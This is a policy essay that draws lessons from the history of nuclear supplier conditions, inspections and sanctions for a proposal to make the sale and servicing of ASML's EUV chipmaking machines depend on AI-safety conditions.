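A country that wants a nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the countries that have them can refuse to share. Economists call a good excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that AI has no input as excludable as these materials. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel and says such a cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them.

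The commentators accept that computing power comes closest, and that TSMC, ASML and Nvidia dominate its supply. But they cite reports that smugglers have taken large numbers of Nvidia's chips to China despite strict controls. They also expect these firms' dominance to be temporary, because Chinese companies have strong economic reasons to catch up.

The smuggling is good evidence that chips are hard to withhold, but not that EUV machines are. A smuggler can carry chips in a suitcase, while an EUV machine fills several cargo planes, and a thief would have to run it without the manufacturer's engineers. Their size may even make the machines easier to withhold than enriched uranium, since the IAEA's yardstick for one bomb is just 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form.

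AI and nuclear technology are more alike than the commentators suggest. They say that AI depends on knowledge that people can copy, while nuclear technology depends on scarce raw materials. But uranium ore is fairly common, and most countries lack the ability to enrich it. In both cases the scarcity comes mainly from a very difficult manufacturing process, and it lasts until someone else masters that process. The commentators' claim that the lead is temporary is therefore more convincing. A condition of supply could work only while China and others had no good substitute for ASML's machines.

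They also argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, whereas the strategic value of AI is a matter of degree. This makes it hopeless to try to keep AI away from a country altogether, but it also means that partial measures can achieve something. A government that gets only half the uranium it wanted may still be able to build a bomb, which would change its position in the world. A developer that gets half the chips it wanted has to train a smaller model, take longer to train it or serve fewer users.

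### Better algorithms

The computing needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year, according to estimates that Barnett cites, while the uranium needed for a bomb hardly changes.

Those estimates have very different implications for a model that needs 100,000 chips to train today. If the factor is 3, a developer could train an equally capable model with about 33,000 chips after one year and 3,700 after three. If it is 60, the developer would need fewer than 1,700 chips after one year and only one after three, which suggests that the higher rate is unlikely to last that long.

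Even the lower estimate weakens the case for restraining AI by withholding machines. In the example above, stopping new sales reduced chip output by 12 percent in the first year. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, they would make up for that loss in about six weeks. Stopping service as well reduced output over three years to between 30 and 50 percent of normal, which better algorithms would make up for in roughly 8 to 13 months.

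This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because researchers find better algorithms by training models to test new ideas, and with fewer chips they could test fewer ideas. It also assumes that developers are trying to reach a fixed level of capability, but the leading ones have combined better algorithms with more chips to train more capable models. OpenAI's site in Abilene is one example of how large their clusters have become.

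Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, feared that using ever more computing power might not deliver rapid breakthroughs, according to a 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers. ASML's customers seem to expect otherwise. Evertiq reported that they kept raising their forecasts, mainly because they expected investment in AI to be large and lasting. If AI developers thought they would soon need only a few thousand chips, chipmakers would probably not be asking about machines for 2030. But some of that demand comes from running finished models for more users, so it doesn't prove that training will always need huge clusters.

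A developer that wants to build the most capable model will probably need a very large cluster for some years to come, and its chipmakers will need ASML's machines. But a developer that only wants to match last year's best model needs far fewer chips, and can avoid training if someone has released the weights of a good enough model. Conditions on machine sales could slow the leading developers or influence how they behave, which would be valuable if the greatest danger comes from the first system of its kind. They would do much less against a danger that arises once many people can run a model that only one company could build a few years earlier.

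## What did nuclear suppliers demand from their buyers?

In the 1950s, nuclear suppliers asked for little more than a promise of peaceful use. By the 1990s, they would not sell a reactor to a country without nuclear weapons unless it let inspectors check all its nuclear material. Suppliers usually added conditions after a buyer had exploited a gap in the old ones. Most buyers accepted the conditions because they got something valuable in return, and anyone who wants to attach conditions to chipmaking machines would need to offer something comparable.

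### From promises to inspections

The United States kept its atomic technology secret until President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech of 1953, which proposed sharing it for peaceful purposes. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a buyer's government had to sign an agreement with the United States before the buyer could receive exports. The government promised to maintain safeguards, not to use American exports for atomic weapons, and not to pass them on except as the agreement allowed.

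Canada asked for less when it supplied India with the CIRUS research reactor. India promised to use it peacefully but accepted no safeguards, partly because the two governments had agreed on the transfer before the IAEA existed, according to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history that draws on British government archives. When India also began looking for a power reactor, the United States called the first meeting of Western suppliers. They failed to agree on common rules because France insisted on judging each sale separately.

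American officials carried out many of the early inspections, and the IAEA, founded in 1957, gradually took over. Its inspectors checked only the item a supplier had sold and the nuclear material that passed through it. A buyer could therefore run an imported reactor under inspection and build another one next door that no inspector could enter.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force in March 1970, legally required suppliers to insist on safeguards. Under Article III.2, members may export nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, to a country without nuclear weapons only if the material is under safeguards. The article does not cover exports to the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises: the United States, Russia (formerly the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China.

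The treaty didn't say which equipment was specially designed. Starting in 1971, fifteen supplier governments met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to draw up a list of it. It became known as the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards. The IAEA published it in September 1974, according to the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Buyers outside the treaty had to promise not to use the goods for nuclear explosives, accept safeguards on them, and re-export them only to countries that accepted safeguards. The rules of this group, the Zangger Committee, were not legally binding, so each member put them into its own export law.

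France had not joined the NPT and would not accept rules tied to it, so after India's 1974 nuclear test the United States brought France together with Britain, Canada, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany for a new series of meetings in London. They quickly agreed that exports should carry safeguards but disagreed on whether these should cover all nuclear activity in the buyer's country, known as full-scope safeguards. By September 1975 British officials believed that four of the seven governments wanted full-scope safeguards and that two more would agree if France did, but France still refused.

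The group, by then fifteen governments, settled for less in September 1977. The IAEA published the resulting London guidelines in February 1978 in *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978). They added physical protection against theft and asked suppliers to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. Under the guidelines, if a supplier passed on enrichment technology, any plant of the same type that the buyer started up in at least the next 20 years would count as a copy and need safeguards. The supplier therefore did not have to prove that the buyer had copied anything.

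In their letters to the IAEA, the governments said they wanted to remove safeguards from "the field of commercial competition". If only one supplier insists on inspections, a buyer can go to another. Chipmakers could do the same if only one maker of etching machines set safety conditions.

The group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), did not hold another full meeting until 1991. The discovery of Iraq's hidden weapons programme brought it back together, and France was by then preparing to join the NPT. In Warsaw in 1992, 17 years after the first London meeting, the members agreed to require full-scope safeguards for all significant new exports to countries without nuclear weapons.

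They also adopted a second list for dual-use goods, such as certain valves, pumps and lasers, which have ordinary industrial uses as well as nuclear ones. Reitmann explains in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* that governments assess the risk of each sale of these goods rather than applying fixed conditions of supply. They ask, for instance, whether the item suits its stated purpose and whether the buyer has a history of secret purchases.

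Suppliers still had to exercise only "restraint" when selling enrichment and reprocessing equipment. The members had been negotiating stricter criteria since 2007 and agreed on them in June 2011. A buyer now has to belong to the NPT, comply with its safeguards agreement and normally have an Additional Protocol in force. The protocol gives IAEA inspectors more information and access to look for undeclared material and activities. Suppliers should also try to deliver enrichment equipment in a form that the buyer can't copy.

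Argentina and Brazil, both members of the NSG, had not accepted the Additional Protocol. About three weeks before the agreement, Goldschmidt (2011), in *NSG Should Lead By Example on Sensitive Technology Transfers*, warned against treating their regional inspection agency as a substitute for the protocol, because the agency did not give the IAEA the same access. The members still accepted a regional arrangement as a stopgap until a buyer adopts the protocol. Because the NSG decides by consensus, two members could weaken a condition that most of the others wanted.

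### One reactor sale, condition by condition

Before an American company can sell a power reactor to a country that has no nuclear weapons, the two governments must conclude a "123 agreement", named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. Congress then has 90 days of continuous session to review it. The agreement permits trade but does not guarantee it, and the company still needs export licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) lists nine conditions that the agreement must contain unless the president grants an exemption.

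The buyer promises not to use the reactor, its fuel or any plutonium from it for a nuclear explosive or any other military purpose. The term "nuclear explosive" matters because India had described its 1974 test as a peaceful nuclear explosion, and a ban on "weapons" alone would have left room for that argument.

The buyer must also accept full-scope safeguards, which cover all of its declared nuclear material. If inspectors saw only the American reactor, the buyer could run it on imported fuel and save its own uranium for a secret weapons programme. Inspectors who track all the declared material have a better chance of noticing if some goes missing.

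Physical protection is meant to stop thieves and terrorists, who are not bound by a government's promise of peaceful use. The buyer's government is responsible for the guards and fences, but it agrees on the level of protection with the supplier. Under the 1978 guidelines, anyone holding two kilograms or more of plutonium had to keep it in an area that only vetted people could enter, with guards in close contact with armed or other response forces.

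A buyer needs American consent to resell the reactor, its fuel or other equipment to a third country, and the United States may consent only if the new owner accepts the same conditions. Otherwise, a country that could not buy from the United States could get the same goods through one that could. This flow-down condition is easier to enforce than one running from ASML to OpenAI, because it applies to a particular reactor or batch of fuel as it passes from one government to another.

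The used fuel contains plutonium, so the buyer also needs American consent to reprocess it. The same applies to enriching American uranium and choosing where to store plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The United States can therefore refuse at the point where a civilian programme could begin producing bomb material. The rule also covers other suppliers' fuel that the buyer uses in the American reactor.

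A buyer that plans to reprocess may have to ask for permission repeatedly. In August 1978 the US Department of Energy told Congress that Japan wanted to send used fuel to Britain for reprocessing. The two governments handled such requests one at a time for ten years, until a revised agreement gave Japan 30 years' advance consent to send fuel to Europe. That gave Japan enough certainty to plan, but the United States gave up much of its chance to reconsider.

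Suppliers required safeguards on the reactor and its material to continue even if the agreement ended. A reactor may run for decades, and the plutonium it produces remains usable for thousands of years. Without this condition, a buyer could wait for the agreement to expire and then use both without safeguards.

Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, found a weakness in the NSG's version of this condition. A country's full-scope safeguards agreement lapses if it leaves the NPT. Under the guidelines, the country is then supposed to sign a new agreement covering what it has imported, when it is least likely to cooperate. He proposed that buyers sign this back-up agreement before delivery, to take effect only if the main one ended. A supplier of chipmaking machines could ask its buyers for a similar back-up agreement.

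Finally, the United States can demand the return of its goods, and of any plutonium produced with them, if the buyer explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement. A reactor that has been running for years is radioactive and would be hard to ship back, so the right is probably more useful for fuel. But it gives the United States a legal claim to material that the buyer might otherwise say it had bought and could keep.

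The ninth condition extends all the others to anything the buyer builds with sensitive American technology, such as the design of an enrichment plant.

Some buyers have promised more than American law requires. In its 2009 agreement, the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing, a commitment American officials called the "gold standard". Taiwan has also made a legally binding commitment not to enrich, while Mexico and Vietnam have made political commitments to buy their fuel on the international market, according to the National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023).

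### Changing the terms after the sale

The U.S. Congress' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* (1978) made most of these conditions compulsory in future American agreements, though some were already normal practice. Congress also tried to bring older customers under the same rules.

| What the Act covered | What the buyer had to accept | If the buyer refused |
|---|---|---|
| New cooperation agreements | All nine conditions | No agreement, unless the president granted an exemption |
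| Existing agreements | The president had to seek the same nine conditions | The Act set no penalty, and trade under the old agreement could continue |
| New export licences | Safeguards, no explosive use, physical protection, and American consent to re-export and reprocessing | No licence, unless the president overrode the refusal |
| Licence applications after September 1979 | Full-scope safeguards as well | No licence, unless the president waived the condition and Congress did not object |

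The Act also listed conduct that would end exports, such as exploding a nuclear device, seriously violating safeguards or helping another country work towards a bomb. In these cases too, the president could allow exports to continue.

The licensing rules gave the United States leverage over reactors it had already sold. A power company that had bought a reactor years earlier still needed fuel, and each shipment needed a licence. To get one, the buyer had to keep safeguards on earlier American exports as well as on the new fuel. The president also had to "vigorously seek" to apply all the new conditions to material and equipment that buyers already had.

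The buyers had planned their nuclear industries under the old terms. A country that had built a reprocessing plant, or paid for space in someone else's, now risked being refused American permission to use it. The European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM), which handles nuclear cooperation for the EU and did so for its predecessor, had signed agreements between 1958 and 1960 that did not give the United States a general right to veto reprocessing. Under the Act, EURATOM faced a ban on American exports unless it granted that right. Congress exempted it for two years if it agreed to negotiate, and after that the president could extend the exemption one year at a time.

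When the Act passed, the United States had agreements with 25 countries, EURATOM and the IAEA. GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed progress three years later in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981). Only Australia, Canada, Indonesia and the IAEA had agreed to new terms that had gone through Congress. Seventeen countries and EURATOM had not revised their agreements. American negotiators had started with the partners most likely to agree, hoping to build momentum, and none of the four was a serious proliferation concern.

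GAO found several reasons for the reluctance. Some governments objected to the United States changing the rules on its own. Others wanted to know how it would use a veto over reprocessing before they granted one, or wanted to see what terms their neighbours got first. Some were waiting for an international study of nuclear fuel that they hoped would support reprocessing. The Act also required the president to consider every year whether to add conditions, which gave buyers reason to fear that any deal would soon change again.

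The effect on sales is less clear. In *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy*, GAO found little evidence that American companies had lost any orders because of the Act itself. But it thought that earlier versions of the same policies had contributed to the loss of reactor orders in Brazil and Iran between 1975 and 1977. Buyers could choose French or German reactors by then, and a supplier with a reputation for changing its terms was at a disadvantage.

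ASML's customers bought their existing EUV machines without any AI safety conditions. If a government suddenly made service depend on such conditions, chipmakers would have much the same complaint as the Europeans did in 1978. They could not turn to a French or German competitor, so they might have to comply, but they would have a strong reason to find or finance a rival to ASML. The government would cause less conflict by attaching the conditions to new machines and major upgrades first and setting a date, several years ahead, for extending them to ordinary service. The NSG did something similar in 1992, when it let suppliers honour existing contracts but expected them to bring those contracts into line as soon as possible.

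### Why buyers agreed

Until the 1970s buyers had few alternatives to the United States, which supplied nearly all the enriched uranium that non-communist countries used in their reactors. But buyers also got a lot in return for accepting inspections.

The NPT was a bargain of this kind. Countries without nuclear weapons gave up the right to make them. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy and promised them access to the technology. By 1981, 112 of them had joined. The nuclear powers also promised to pursue disarmament, though buyers have often complained that they did too little.

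Under Atoms for Peace, the American government also paid part of the cost of research reactors abroad, and its Export-Import Bank later lent foreign buyers money for power reactors. A poor country could therefore get a reactor it could not have afforded alone, and if it had no plans to build a bomb, it gave up little by promising not to.

The United States also offered fuel as an inducement. The 1978 Act committed it to be a reliable supplier to countries with good non-proliferation policies. Congress asked for plans for an international fuel authority and a reserve of enriched uranium that could run about 100 big reactors for a year. The authority was meant to benefit only countries that accepted full-scope safeguards, made no nuclear explosives and built no new enrichment or reprocessing plants of their own.

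GAO concluded in 1981 that the fuel assurances either had not materialised or were not much of an incentive. The world was heading for a surplus of enrichment capacity, which made a promise of supply less valuable. Foreign governments also doubted that the United States would keep its word, and a bigger stockpile could not fix that. An American offer to store some of their used fuel, which would have given them less reason to reprocess it, had made no progress in three years.

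Buyers could want inspections for their own reasons. A government without a bomb programme gains little from hiding its reactors, but it may gain a great deal from knowing what is in its neighbour's. Argentina and Brazil, long-standing rivals with ambitious nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency to account for their nuclear material. In 1991 they signed an agreement with that agency and the IAEA for full safeguards in both countries. Inspections of the other country were useful to each of them whether or not suppliers required them.

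Most NSG members are also buyers, since few have a complete nuclear fuel industry. When they import, they must give the same assurances they demand when they export. This makes the conditions easier to defend than if a few sellers imposed them only on outsiders.

Even so, many developing countries regarded the group as a cartel. France opposed another meeting in 1977 partly because it feared that non-members would think the suppliers were uniting against them. Conferences of NPT members have repeatedly asked suppliers not to let export rules hamper peaceful nuclear energy. The NSG replies that almost all its refusals have concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Reitmann adds that in 2022 the EU blocked only 0.04 percent of its exports, by value or volume, under export controls of all kinds. That figure covers every sort of trade, so it is weak evidence of how often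 countries gave up on a reactor because they disliked the conditions.

### What could chipmakers and governments get in return?

A country buying its first reactor in the 1950s got something it could not get any other way. TSMC and Samsung, by contrast, already buy EUV machines without making any promises about AI. A safety condition would only make these purchases more burdensome for them, unless the supplier or its government offered something new.

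One possibility is earlier delivery, which would be valuable while EUV machines are scarce. But this works only while some customers refuse the conditions, because if every chipmaker accepted them, nobody would move up the queue.

A long guarantee of service might be better, because all customers could have one. ASML and the Dutch government could promise parts, repairs and upgrades for ten years to any chipmaker that let inspectors see its production records and passed the inspections. The government would also promise not to add conditions during that time, as many nuclear buyers wanted Washington to do. It could also offer cheap loans, although TSMC needs them much less than a new chipmaker would.

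Countries without advanced fabs might want computing power more than machines. Suppliers could guarantee chips, or time on computers abroad, to countries that admitted inspectors to their large data centres and agreed not to build advanced fabs. The United Arab Emirates made a comparable choice when it gave up enrichment and relied on imported fuel. Suppliers could also offer a share in the benefits of AI, as O'Keefe proposes. As with nuclear fuel, the value of the offer would depend on the supplier's reputation for keeping its promises. A government that expected the next American president to cut off its chips would have good reason to want its own fab.

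The suppliers have the most to offer China, which cannot buy EUV machines. Chinese chipmakers might accept intrusive inspections to get them. But selling them would reverse the policy of denying China the machines, and would also help China make chips for its military. Inspectors might be able to check how many AI chips a Chinese fab made, but its engineers would keep what they learned from the machines.

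Mutual inspection would not require suppliers to hand over any technology. An American developer may be reluctant to slow down for safety testing because it fears a Chinese competitor won't, and the Chinese developer may have the same worry. If inspectors could check both, each would get useful information about the other in return for accepting limits on itself. Chipmakers would also accept production reporting more readily if their competitors had to do it too.

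The nuclear rules would be a poor model for AI in one respect, because they largely exempted the five recognised nuclear powers from the conditions they set for other countries. An AI agreement that did the same for the United States and China would exempt the countries where most of the leading developers work.

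## How were nuclear conditions enforced when buyers broke them?

Nuclear suppliers were most successful when they threatened to withhold something the buyer still needed. Once a buyer had what it wanted, as India did by 1974, cutting off supplies could not undo the damage. Early contracts were also vague about what the buyer had promised, so it was hard to show that a buyer had broken them.

### India and the word "peaceful"

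Canada supplied India's CIRUS reactor, which ran from 1960 to 2010. The reactor needed heavy water, which slows neutrons so that a reactor can run on natural uranium. The United States sold India a supply under a contract that the State Department (1970) quoted in a telegram to its embassy in New Delhi. The quoted clause limited the water to "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes" and did not mention explosives.

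By 1968 Canada had found signs that India might be developing a nuclear device, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. In November 1970 the United States told India that using the plutonium in a "peaceful nuclear explosion" would be incompatible with their agreements. India answered that it did not intend to build weapons but could use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*. The heavy water was already in the reactor by the time the two governments openly disagreed about what India had promised.

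India exploded its device on May 18, 1974, using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. That day, the American diplomat Schneider (1974) recalled a 1972 Canadian warning in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*. Canada's nuclear regulator had thought India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses. According to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), an official post-mortem criticised American intelligence agencies for "waffling judgments" and for failing to follow up leads.

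Canada immediately suspended all nuclear cooperation with India and made the suspension permanent in 1976. The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, an anti-nuclear campaign group, calls this a relatively empty gesture, because India went on to build four more reactors of the Canadian type without Canada's help. The suspension also did not stop CIRUS, which ran for another 36 years. But it may have mattered more as a warning to other countries. An official argued in a memorandum in the files of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, that other countries capable of building a bomb were watching how suppliers treated India.

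ASML has a stronger hold on its customers than Canada had over India's CIRUS reactor, because EUV machines need ASML's parts and engineers. But a promise to use chips only for "safe" AI would cause the same trouble as a promise of "peaceful" use. A developer could train a dangerous model, call its own tests sufficient and deny that anyone had broken the condition. To enforce it, ASML would have to cut off a chipmaker over a disputed definition of "safe". A contract would be easier to enforce if it banned something specific, such as selling AI chips to a data centre that refuses inspection, and specified who would decide whether the ban had been broken.

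### Fuel for Tarapur

The United States had more leverage over Tarapur, a power station near Bombay (now Mumbai) with two American-built reactors. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States was to supply all the reactors' enriched uranium for 30 years. It kept sending fuel after India's 1974 nuclear test because IAEA inspectors checked the fuel and none of it had been used in the device.

India then refused to accept the full-scope safeguards that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required for further exports. In May 1980 the NRC rejected licences for 38 tons of Tarapur fuel, but President Carter overrode it the following month. The House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to block the shipments, but the Senate supported Carter 48 to 46. Both chambers had to object to stop the exports, so the licences went through.

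In a roundtable by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), the historian Jayita Sarkar includes Carter's waivers for India among many exceptions that made American policy look selective. But the United States had a good reason to hesitate before cutting off India's fuel. Used fuel containing plutonium had piled up at Tarapur for years. India argued that if the Americans stopped supplying fuel, it would no longer be bound by the agreement, which required American consent for reprocessing. A cut-off might therefore have left India free to extract the plutonium, the material the United States most wanted to control.

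In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. Tarapur stayed under safeguards, and India kept inspectors out of its other plants. General nuclear trade with India resumed only after suppliers exempted the country from their rules in 2008.

A chipmaker could not replace ASML as easily as India replaced its fuel supplier, but it could copy India's legal argument. If ASML suspended service, the chipmaker could claim that ASML had broken the contract, disconnect its machines from ASML's telemetry and send the inspectors home. To prevent this, the contract would have to require monitoring to continue during a suspension. The government would also need a way to enforce that clause, since ASML would already have carried out its main threat.

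### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, began working towards a bomb in 1970, when the United States announced that it would cut its forces there from 63,000 to 42,000. By late 1973 he had a $2 billion plan to build a nuclear weapons capability within ten years. The United States learned of the plan in November 1974.

Canada was then negotiating to sell South Korea a power reactor and a research reactor. Because of what India had done, the Canadian cabinet decided in December 1974 that South Korea would have to ratify the NPT first. Canada's foreign minister said so in a letter on January 6, 1975, and South Korea ratified the treaty on April 23.

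*The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) uses diplomatic cables to show that by February 26 a Canadian diplomat in Seoul had heard, in confidence, that Park had decided to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many scholars credit the US Congress for the ratification, but the senator who proposed holding up a loan for another South Korean reactor did not do so until March 7.

Ratifying the treaty meant accepting inspections, but Park kept his secret programme. In 1975 his government negotiated with France for a small reprocessing plant. According to Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (2012), American officials threatened to stop helping South Korea's civilian nuclear industry and, more importantly, to withdraw the remaining American troops. South Korea cancelled the plant that December and ended the weapons programme a year later. Cleary thinks South Korea's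 military and economic dependence on the United States mattered more than skilful diplomacy. He adds that Park had hoped the United States would come to accept a South Korean bomb, as it had Israel's.

Taiwan also relied on the United States for reactor fuel and weapons. It had a Canadian research reactor similar to CIRUS and was experimenting with reprocessing. When evidence of this work emerged in 1976, the United States threatened to end nuclear cooperation, and Taiwan promised to stop. American officials then made it dismantle its reprocessing laboratory. In 1988, a senior Taiwanese scientist working for the CIA revealed that the weapons work had continued, and American officials had the research reactor shut down.

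In *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, which includes Taiwan as a case study, the political scientist Nicholas Miller concluded that a credible threat of sanctions can stop a programme already under way if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of punishment. This fits Taiwan, although the United States needed an informant to find out that its first success in stopping the programme had not lasted.

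Canada got South Korea to sign a treaty by withholding a sale, but ending the weapons programme took a threat to the country's defence. A threat to withhold service would probably be enough to make TSMC open its production records, which would do it little harm. The threat might not be enough to make TSMC give up its best AI customers without support from the United States, on which Taiwan still relies for weapons.

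### Pressing the seller

In 1976 Pakistan sought a reprocessing plant from France. It had not yet broken any condition, and France had insisted on safeguards for the plant. But Pakistan had only one power reactor and little civilian use for plutonium. Philip Habib, a senior American diplomat, told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, wanted to build a bomb.

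The United States first pressed the buyer, Pakistan, to give up the plant. President Ford wrote to Bhutto in March, and in August his government offered 100 fighter aircraft in exchange, but Bhutto refused. The threat to withhold weapons was weak because Pakistan had received few since an American arms embargo in 1965. Cleary also blames Kissinger for holding back only the aircraft when he could have stopped all military aid.

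Ford could not persuade France to break its contract either, though France agreed not to sell any more reprocessing plants. Carter made getting France to cancel a priority, as Stewart describes, and France pulled out in 1978. Unsurprisingly, France gave way before Pakistan did, because it stood to lose a sale while Pakistan believed its security was at stake. By then, however, Pakistan was developing centrifuges to enrich uranium and no longer needed the French plant to get a bomb.

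The United States had less success with West Germany, which agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology along with reactors worth between $2 billion and $8 billion. Ford and Kissinger disliked the deal but did not bring it up at three meetings with the German chancellor that year, because West Germany was an important ally and they had other business with it. The Americans obtained stricter safeguards, and the sale went ahead.

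Washington could put similar pressure on the Dutch government or ASML to stop servicing a particular fab. If they agreed, the chipmaker would look for parts and skilled engineers elsewhere, much as Pakistan looked for another route to a bomb. An effective service ban would therefore have to cover ASML's subcontractors, dealers in used machines and perhaps former employees. It would also work only if the chipmaker's government cared less about the dispute than Pakistan cared about its bomb.

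### Norway's unused inspection rights

In 1959 Norway sold Israel 20 tonnes of heavy water for a reactor at Dimona. Israel promised to use it peacefully and gave Norway the right to inspect it. Norwegian inspectors went once, in 1961, before the reactor was running. With French help, Israel was secretly building the reactor and a reprocessing plant. American intelligence discovered the project within a few years but tended to underestimate its progress throughout the 1960s (Miller, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, 2017).

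Norway pressed Israel about its heavy water only after 1986, when Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave details of Israel's weapons work to a British newspaper. Israel refused to let inspectors check the heavy water, but in 1990 it agreed to return about half. Heavy water can stay in use for decades, so the reactor did not depend on new supplies that Norway could withhold.

The United States did better by setting its terms before delivery. In 1974 it planned to sell power reactors to Israel, then demanded safeguards on all of Israel's nuclear facilities. O'Mahoney reports that Israel backed away from the deal, perhaps because it did not want inspectors at Dimona. Losing the sale didn't affect Israel's existing weapons programme, but the United States avoided adding to it.

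ASML's engineers visit fabs far more often than Norway's inspectors visited Dimona. But they go to repair machines, and reporting an important customer would be bad for ASML's business. Someone else should inspect the production records, on dates fixed in the contract. If a chipmaker refused a visit, service could stop automatically after a set period, so officials would not have to start a diplomatic dispute each time.

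### Who found out, and what could they withhold?

| Case | How the breach or plan came to light | How long it took to respond | What the supplier could withhold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRUS, India | India's test, after years of suspicion | Canada acted within days of the test | Future cooperation, but nothing CIRUS needed | CIRUS kept running |
| Tarapur, India | India's test at another site led to new conditions | Six years from the test to the refusal of licences | Enriched uranium | Carter overrode the refusal and France later took over supply |
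| South Korea | American intelligence | 13 months from discovery to cancellation of the plant | Reactors, loans and military protection | South Korea gave up the plant, then the weapons programme |
| Taiwan | Evidence of reprocessing in 1976 and an informant in 1988 | Months in both cases | Fuel, nuclear cooperation and weapons | Taiwan stopped, resumed and stopped again |
| French plant for Pakistan | American officials judged that the plant made little civilian sense | About two years | The plant itself, much of which France had yet to deliver | France cancelled, and Pakistan turned to centrifuges |
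| Heavy water in Israel | Mainly a former technician's disclosures | More than 25 years after the sale | Nothing the reactor needed | Israel returned about half |

In all of these cases, the decisive evidence came from spies, insiders or the buyer itself, not from the supplier's routine inspections. ASML's telemetry would probably not reveal a secret sale of AI chips either. An employee of the chipmaker or its customer would be more likely to expose it, so a supplier that wanted to learn of such sales would need to give those employees a safe way to report them.

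Delays would also matter more for chips than they did for reactors. If a government took six years to act, as the United States did over Tarapur, the AI chips would be obsolete, and the chipmaker would have had plenty of time to stockpile parts. A rule that suspended service 60 days after an unanswered inspection report would give the chipmaker much less time to prepare.

### Do threatened cut-offs deter?

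O'Mahoney notes that Italy, Japan and South Korea all gave in to suppliers' threats before any supplier had to carry them out. After India's test, some Italian officials wanted Italy to stay out of the NPT, which it had signed but not ratified. In March 1975 Canada told Italy that it would consider a request for uranium only after ratification, and American officials hinted that loans for new reactors might also be at risk. Italy ratified within two months, and its prime minister, Aldo Moro, said that uranium suppliers had made ratification a condition. Japan, which was also worried about its fuel supply, ratified in June 1976.

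A study that counted only actual cut-offs would miss all three successes. Suppose 20 governments are thinking about building a bomb. Fifteen drop the idea because a supplier they depend on threatens sanctions. The other five go ahead, the supplier imposes sanctions, and one gives in. The study would record a success rate of one in five, although threatened or actual sanctions changed the behaviour of 16 of the 20 governments.

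Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) is the best-known attempt to measure this hidden effect. It analyses countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, along with a new dataset on American nonproliferation sanctions. A low success rate alone doesn't establish the effect, because useless threats would produce one too. Miller therefore looked at how much each country depended on the United States for trade and security, and whether Congress had yet made the threat of sanctions credible, as it did in the late 1970s.

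Miller found that from then on sanctions rarely stopped existing weapons programmes but did deter dependent countries from starting new ones. The governments that still tried to build a bomb were mostly isolated ones with little to lose. His later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, counts 22 cases in which the United States imposed sanctions over a weapons programme already under way, of which only three (14 percent) succeeded. But he says that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started such a programme since the late 1970s.

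He makes a similar argument about nuclear power. When he wrote in 2017, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Most of the others had to import their fuel and could lose their supply. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries ran or started building power reactors without ever pursuing a bomb. This is weaker evidence for deterrence, since a government that doesn't want a bomb has less reason to mind depending on foreign fuel.

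The reviewers in the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues mostly accepted that sanctions had an effect but questioned how large it was. Julia Macdonald pointed out that suppliers began coordinating their export controls at about the same time. She also thought Miller relied too much on whether governments gave in to judge whether they had believed the threat. Matthew Fuhrmann wondered how much of the effect came from the NPT.

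Miller replied that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started weapons programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was already in force. He also argued that export controls would have held back other countries, not just America's allies. These are good answers, but he conceded he had little evidence of what leaders said in private. American military protection may also explain part of the pattern, because a country that trusts its protector has less need for a bomb.

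Chipmakers that use EUV depend on ASML at least as heavily as most of these countries depended on American fuel. But a threat to stop service is less credible than the American threats were, since ASML would lose income and hurt innocent customers. A law requiring suspension after a proven breach would make the threat more credible, as Congress did for American threats. However, Miller studied threats to trade, aid and military support as well as nuclear supplies. He doubts that export controls and safeguards achieve much without sanctions behind them, which is a reason not to expect too much from a threat to withhold service alone.

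The selection problem would affect ASML too. The chipmakers most dependent on its service would probably comply, so the first to defy it would be one with a large stock of parts, experienced engineers and a government willing to cover its losses. Stopping service to that chipmaker might have little effect for a year or more. Critics would say the policy had failed, even if the threat was still deterring every other chipmaker from defying ASML.

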